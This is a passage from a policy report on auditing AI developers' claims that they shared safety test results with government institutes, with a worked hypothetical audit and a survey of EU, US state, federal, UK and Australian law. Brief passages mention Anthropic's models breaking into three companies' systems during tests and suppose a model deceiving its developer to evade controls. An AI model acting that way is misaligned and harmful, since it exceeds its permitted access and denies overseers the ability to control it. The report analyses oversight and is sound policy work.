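An auditor with access to confidential records may not be able to publish the evidence it relies on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive confidential data to examine how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and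 couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know which conclusions rest on redacted evidence, though they have to trust METR's account of that evidence.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

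In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined a February report in which Anthropic had used a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of later evidence, including its own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. If METR had published only its verdict, readers would have thought it accepted Anthropic's reasoning.

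### An audit of one sharing claim

These METR reviews covered risk, not what Anthropic sent to governments. An audit of a sharing claim would be narrower. Suppose Halden announces in July, "In the first half of the year, we shared our findings on serious risks with the institute before every release."

The auditor starts with the confidential agreement because the announcement doesn't define "findings" or "serious risks". In this example, the agreement covers every completed cyber or biology test on a version Halden is considering for release. Halden must send each result within 14 days and before the model's release. The auditor rewrites the claim in those terms, sets the period as 1 January to 30 June, and asks both sides to accept the wording before she opens any records.

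The auditor gets each log directly from the organisation that keeps it, so that Halden can't edit the institute's copy. Halden's log lists 120 results, and the institute's lists 119. Signed receipts would make it easy to match the two logs. Without them, she compares the files themselves, along with dates, model versions and covering messages.

To look for results that Halden never sent, the auditor needs a list that Halden made for another purpose. Halden's computing system records every job that runs on its chips so that the finance team can charge each department. These records show 400 test jobs on possible release versions. Many were trial runs or concerned other subjects, so she has to read the files to see which results were due. She picks 60 jobs at random and finds one completed power-grid test that isn't in either log.

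One omission in 60 jobs suggests about seven in all 400, but the sample is small, so the auditor can be 95% confident only that there are no more than 28. She therefore examines all the remaining power-grid tests and finds a second that Halden didn't send. In both omitted tests, the model had succeeded in helping with an attack.

Next she interviews the engineers who ran the tests, the employee who sent the results and the manager who approved them, each in private. She asks the engineers which results were surprising and what happened to them, because an engineer asked "Did you share everything?" would probably say yes. One engineer says that the two successes seemed to come from a faulty setup. The auditor finds a message from the time with the same explanation, but no record that anyone fixed the setup and repeated the tests.

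Employees may hold back in such interviews because they fear retaliation or breaking a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues recommend that staff be able to report concerns anonymously and that managers explain clearly what staff may tell a reviewer.

The auditor now has three discrepancies to classify.

| Discrepancy | Explanation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Halden logged 120 results and the institute 119 | The institute filed two results under one entry, and it has both | Record-keeping error: no effect on the claim |
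| Halden's log says it sent a result on 28 March, but the institute received it on 3 April, two days after the model's release | The upload failed and nobody noticed until after the release | Late delivery: the claim is false for this result |
| Two successful power-grid tests are in neither log | An engineer thought the setup was faulty and put them aside | Omission: the claim is false for both results, and the institute underestimated the risk |

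The auditor classifies each discrepancy by what the agreement required and how it affected the institute, so she doesn't have to decide whether the engineer was honest. If the agreement had excluded tests with a documented fault, she would have had to check whether the fault was real.

Her public conclusion might read:

> Halden's claim was not fully accurate. All 120 results in its log reached the institute, but one arrived two days after the model's release. Halden did not send two other results that were due, both of which showed that its model could help with an attack. We checked every power-grid test and a random sample of 60 of 400 test jobs, so there may be other omissions. We did not look for tests run outside Halden's main computing system, and we have no opinion on whether its models are safe.

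The auditor could also have accurately reported that 119 of the 122 results known to be due, or about 98%, had arrived on time, but this would have hidden the two results the institute most needed to see.

### Who pays and who can stop the audit

Companies normally choose and pay their own auditors. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors may be too lenient because they want to keep large clients, and that small audit firms may feel this pressure most. Brundage and colleagues want other ways of paying for audits. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", similar to the American body that oversees companies' financial auditors. It could revoke auditors' accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Some contributors to the Brundage paper work for METR and Apollo Research, which could carry out such audits. They therefore have an interest in the market they propose,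 though their rules would also constrain their employers.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) suggests that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can identify evaluators who are careless or too friendly to a company. This check doesn't require a new body. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, also thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify. Claims about sharing data can be vague too, but an auditor who knows what a company was supposed to share can check them mostly from files and dates.

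Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Social ties matter less when the auditor is comparing two logs, because someone else can repeat the comparison.

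Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer while audits are voluntary. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that could let a developer withdraw before an assessor publishes anything. If Halden had such a clause, it could end the audit as soon as the auditor found the two missing tests. The contract should at least let the auditor announce that Halden stopped the audit. Some laws now require audits, which makes it harder for a company to refuse.

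### Security, classified tests and scarce experts

Outside reviewers can create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room. Halden's auditor would need to see test results and logs but not the model's weights, so she would be less of a risk than an assessor who studies how the model works. She could do all her reading on Halden's computers and take away only her notes, after Halden had checked them for secrets.

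If some of the testing is classified, an auditor without clearance can't read the logs and may not know that a test took place. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors for President Trump's classified testing programme. It objects that the NSA's director both decides which models the programme covers and sets the standard for them. Centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute already do AI and cybersecurity work for the government. Their government agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from AI developers.

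The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers both manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Government agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services for federal use.

Using the centres would give the programme expert assessors with no financial stake in the developers. The centres would be less independent when auditing sharing, because they work for some of the agencies whose logs they would be checking. A centre might be reluctant to report that the NSA had lost a file or recorded the wrong date. The public would learn the findings only if the government let the centre publish an unclassified summary, such as how many models were due and how many arrived on time.

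Few people know enough about both AI and auditing. Homewood and colleagues rate the large accounting firms highly for compliance work but low for knowledge of advanced AI, and give specialists such as METR the opposite ratings. They suggest combining the two. Charnock and colleagues add that embedded assessments may take specialists away from testing models before release, so using those specialists to audit data sharing could weaken the tests whose results companies are supposed to share.

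An audit of data sharing could use these specialists sparingly. Accountants could compare Halden's logs with the institute's and trace late deliveries without knowing how the model works. They would need an AI specialist mainly to decide which of the 60 sampled tests the agreement covered and whether the power-grid setup was really faulty.

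## Laws that require disclosure and punish false claims

Halden's auditor could read its records only because Halden had agreed. Where the law imposes a duty to disclose, an authority can order a company to produce its logs without the company's agreement, and the company risks a penalty if it refuses or answers falsely. The European Union has given a regulator such powers over the most capable models. Three American states have passed narrower laws, and older laws against lying to the government, customers and investors also apply. Legislators wrote none of these laws with safety institutes in mind, so they only partly cover a company's promise to an institute.

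### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can ask for the developer's technical documents, which include test results.

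Companies that sign a more detailed, voluntary code of practice send the AI Office a report on each model they release, along with any reports they have from outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that the code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

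If the documents don't settle a question, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through a private connection or to its source code. A company that refuses, or that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The word "incomplete" matters most for a case like Halden's. If the AI Office asked for every power-grid test and Halden sent only the ten failures, the Commission could fine it for leaving out the two successes, even if the omission was only negligent. An engineer's honest belief that the setup was faulty wouldn't necessarily excuse the company.

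The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI and did not change the starting date for these powers. The Commission does not seem to have fined any developer yet, but it has had these powers for only four months, which is a short time for a European enforcement case. The AI Office can also request documents without announcing it, so outsiders may not know how much it has done.

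The AI Office can use these powers only to check compliance with the Act or to investigate systemic risks. It could reasonably ask whether UK AISI tested a model, because outside testing is part of managing those risks. It would have much less reason to ask whether Anthropic sent Australia its usage data.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue is above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of the system card. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results and "the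 extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

That last phrase is the closest any of the state laws comes to requiring disclosure of government testing. Halden could satisfy it by writing "several outside organisations tested the model", without naming them or giving the test dates or model versions. The law doesn't define "third-party evaluators" or require a company to use any, so a developer that had given no government a model could comply by saying so.

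SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Suppose Halden, a large developer, says "We shared our results with the institute" but left out its two power-grid successes. California's attorney general would have to show that the statement concerned catastrophic risk, that it was materially misleading, and that it fell outside an exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

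The first of these could be hard. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. These kinds include a model giving expert help with a biological or nuclear weapon, and a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Halden's tests measured whether its model could help someone attack a power grid. Because a person would direct the attack, Halden's lawyers could argue that the tests didn't concern catastrophic risk. They would also rely on the engineer's belief about the faulty setup. A false claim about usage data, such as the share of conversations concerning health, would almost certainly fall outside the ban.

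The attorney general has a simpler case when a company breaks its own framework. If Halden promised in its framework to give CAISI every new model at least 21 days before release, missing a deadline would violate the framework and therefore the law. But companies avoid such promises in their current frameworks. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks provide for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's does so "when available and feasible". A company can also remove a promise if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

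SB 53 also requires confidential reports. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The state may pass incident reports to the federal government, so one could reach CAISI indirectly.

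The definition of an incident is narrow, however. According to an official analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators limited some categories to events that cause actual harm. They also added the good-faith exception and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. When Anthropic's models broke into three companies' systems during tests, nobody died and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. An event like that might count only if the model had also deceived its developer to evade controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

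SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If CAISI's unpublished agreements count as contracts and require secrecy about its tests, a company might be allowed to leave those tests out of its transparency report.

In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which the company denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took OpenAI to court. He accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The accusation concerns safeguards, but a ruling on whether OpenAI misled the public could show how precise a company's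 safety claims have to be.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), largely copies California's framework and transparency report requirements and its ban on false statements. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for violations after the first.

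New York's law is easier to extend than California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules, and the law explicitly lets it consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office might be able to require developers to list which government institutes tested each model, and when, without another vote by legislators. It has opened registration for large developers, and on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

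Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the third to regulate large developers in this way and the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year. Registration starts on 1 January 2027. Developers must publish a framework and undergo audits from 1 January 2028, but a company that qualifies as large after that date gets 90 days before its audit duty begins. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the penalties match New York's.

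The audit could expose a false claim that would go undetected under the rest of the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts its ban on false statements in the same section as the duties the auditor must check, so she would have to consider whether Halden had made misleading claims about catastrophic risk. She could see all the company materials she reasonably needed, including unredacted ones. Neither she nor Halden may have a financial interest in the other, and Halden can't make her fee depend on the result. Halden must publish a redacted copy of her report within 30 days of receiving it.

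She still has no right to see CAISI's or UK AISI's log of what arrived, so she could miss a failed upload.

### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person who knows that a result is missing. California bars developers from punishing certain staff who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues over her dismissal, for example, and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

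SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out a lawyer or policy officer who deals with institutes. California's general whistleblower law protects other staff who report violations. SB 53 protects covered employees when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. That list presumably includes CAISI, but it excludes UK AISI and journalists. An employee who told UK AISI that Anthropic had withheld a result would have to rely on other protections.

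Illinois has similar rules. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law.

### Federal opposition to state laws

These state laws might not last. The Institute for Law & AI describes two attempts in Congress to block state AI laws in 2025. The House passed a broad moratorium in May, but Congress removed it from the final bill. Republicans tried again in November through a defence bill. President Trump then warned states not to regulate AI, but six months later more of them were doing so, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

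In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft AI bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. A federal disclosure duty might work better for verification than three state ones, since CAISI is also federal, but only if the duty covered testing by safety institutes.

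xAI has also gone to court, bringing constitutional challenges to a California law on disclosing training data and to Colorado's AI Act (Simpson 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*). Neither case concerns SB 53, but a ruling that a state can't force developers to disclose such information could weaken it. None of these efforts had stopped New York's law by mid-November, when the state was still preparing to enforce it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state laws.

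### Lying to agencies, customers and investors

Older American laws don't depend on a model's size or the definition of catastrophic risk. The table shows how three of them apply to the claim "We shared our results with the institute".

| Law | What the authority must prove | Does an honest mistake count? |
|---|---|---|
| False statements to federal agencies (section 1001 of the federal criminal code) | Halden told the government something false that could have influenced it | No, the falsehood must be knowing and wilful |
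| Deceptive claims to consumers (section 5 of the FTC Act) | The claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices | Yes, the regulator needn't prove intent |
| Misleading investors (Rule 10b-5) | The claim was false or misleading, mattered to a reasonable investor, and was connected with buying or selling securities | No, there must be intent or, in most courts, recklessness |

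No prosecutor or regulator appears to have used any of these laws against a claim about sharing with a safety institute.

Whether Halden committed a crime depends heavily on what it told CAISI. If it sent ten results with a note reading "These are all our results", and the sender knew about the other two, the note would be a false statement to a federal agency, punishable by up to five years in prison. If Halden sent the ten without comment, a prosecutor would have to argue that it concealed the others. A federal appeals court held in 2008 that concealment is a crime under this law only if there was a legal duty to disclose. A voluntary agreement might not create such a duty. CAISI could easily solve this by asking companies to sign a statement that each delivery is complete.

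An order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to report the results of safety tests to the federal government (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Consumer law has a much closer precedent. In 2018 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused ReadyTech of falsely claiming that it was being certified under Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for handling Europeans' data. The Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI, ran the scheme. The FTC could check such claims against the department's public list of members, whereas CAISI publishes no list of the models it has received. A regulator would also have to show that Halden's customers cared about government testing, which seems plausible for a bank or a hospital but less so for someone using a chatbot to plan meals.

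State consumer laws work similarly. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, alleging that the company misrepresented ChatGPT.

Laws against misleading investors cover private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones. They are well suited to half-truths like Halden's, which mention the sharing but omit the worst results. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI, though under separate rules for advisers. Export controls have now taken two Anthropic models off the market, which would make it easier to argue that investors care about government testing.

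### Britain and Australia

Britain's governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In that July's King's Speech, which set out its programme, the government said it would seek to establish "appropriate legislation". In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri confirmed that UK AISI still had no power to compel access.

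Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the institute less dependent on early access. For instance, it could help set requirements for British firms that test AI, and the national accreditation service could certify the firms that meet them. This would give Britain more qualified testers, but they would need access too.

Australia's institute has no regulatory powers, but it is part of the government, and Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to knowingly give a government body information that is false or that is misleading because of what it leaves out. The maximum sentence is 12 months in prison. On its face, this offence fits Halden's ten results better than the American law does. Australian consumer law also treats a promise about the future as misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for it. That might apply if Anthropic had promised to share findings without planning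 to, but probably not if it made the promise sincerely and later broke it.

### Would compulsion make companies less candid?

The best argument for leaving sharing voluntary is that institutes learn a lot from informal conversations, such as the weekly meetings between OpenAI and UK AISI in 2025. If anything an engineer mentioned could later support a fine, the company's lawyers would want to check it first. Charnock and colleagues report that developers worry about legal risks from outside assessments, including orders to disclose what assessors find. A LessWrong discussion, *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, similarly argues that a company has a reason to make no public statements about catastrophic risk if it can be punished for a misleading one.

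This is a real drawback, and the good-faith exceptions in the state laws only partly address it, because a company might win its case and still regret having spoken.

Voluntary sharing has failed for reasons unrelated to candour. In September 2026, a White House request was apparently enough to interrupt British access. Voluntary sharing is also least reliable when it matters most, because a company with an alarming result has the strongest reason to delay. Kolt and colleagues propose an incentive instead of a penalty: only developers that report information about risks would receive what other developers report. This could work well between companies that learn from each other's mistakes, but it would do little to persuade a company far ahead of its rivals or one under pressure from its own government.

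The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. That seems right for sharing too, if the compulsory part stays small. Companies could be required to tell an institute that a model exists, when it will be released and how many serious-risk tests they ran. This would hardly discourage engineers from speaking openly, because none of those facts depends on their judgement. Their early warnings do depend on it, so those need protection. In American aviation, airlines must report accidents, while pilots can confidentially report their own mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. A similar rule for AI could stop regulators from using a voluntary warning as evidence against the company,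 unless the company had hidden something it was required to report.

### Powers and penalties as of December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Access right | Reporting duty | Maximum penalty | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models | Notice of the largest models; serious incidents; test records on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Limited; most reports are confidential |
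| California | No right to test models; attorney general can subpoena records | Internal-use risk summaries; incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Frameworks and transparency reports; yearly incident totals from 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | No right to test models | Registration; internal-use risk summaries; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Frameworks and transparency reports; yearly incident totals from 2028 |
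| Illinois, in stages from January 2027 | Independent auditor can see company records from 2028 | Registration; internal-use risk summaries; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | As in New York, with incident totals from 2029; redacted audit reports |
| US federal government | None for CAISI; testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary | None to CAISI | Five years in prison for knowingly false statements to an agency | Whatever CAISI chooses to publish |
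| United Kingdom | None for UK AISI | None to UK AISI | None for refusing access | Whatever UK AISI chooses to publish |
| Australia | None for the institute | None to the institute | 12 months in prison for knowingly giving the government false information | Whatever the institute chooses to publish |
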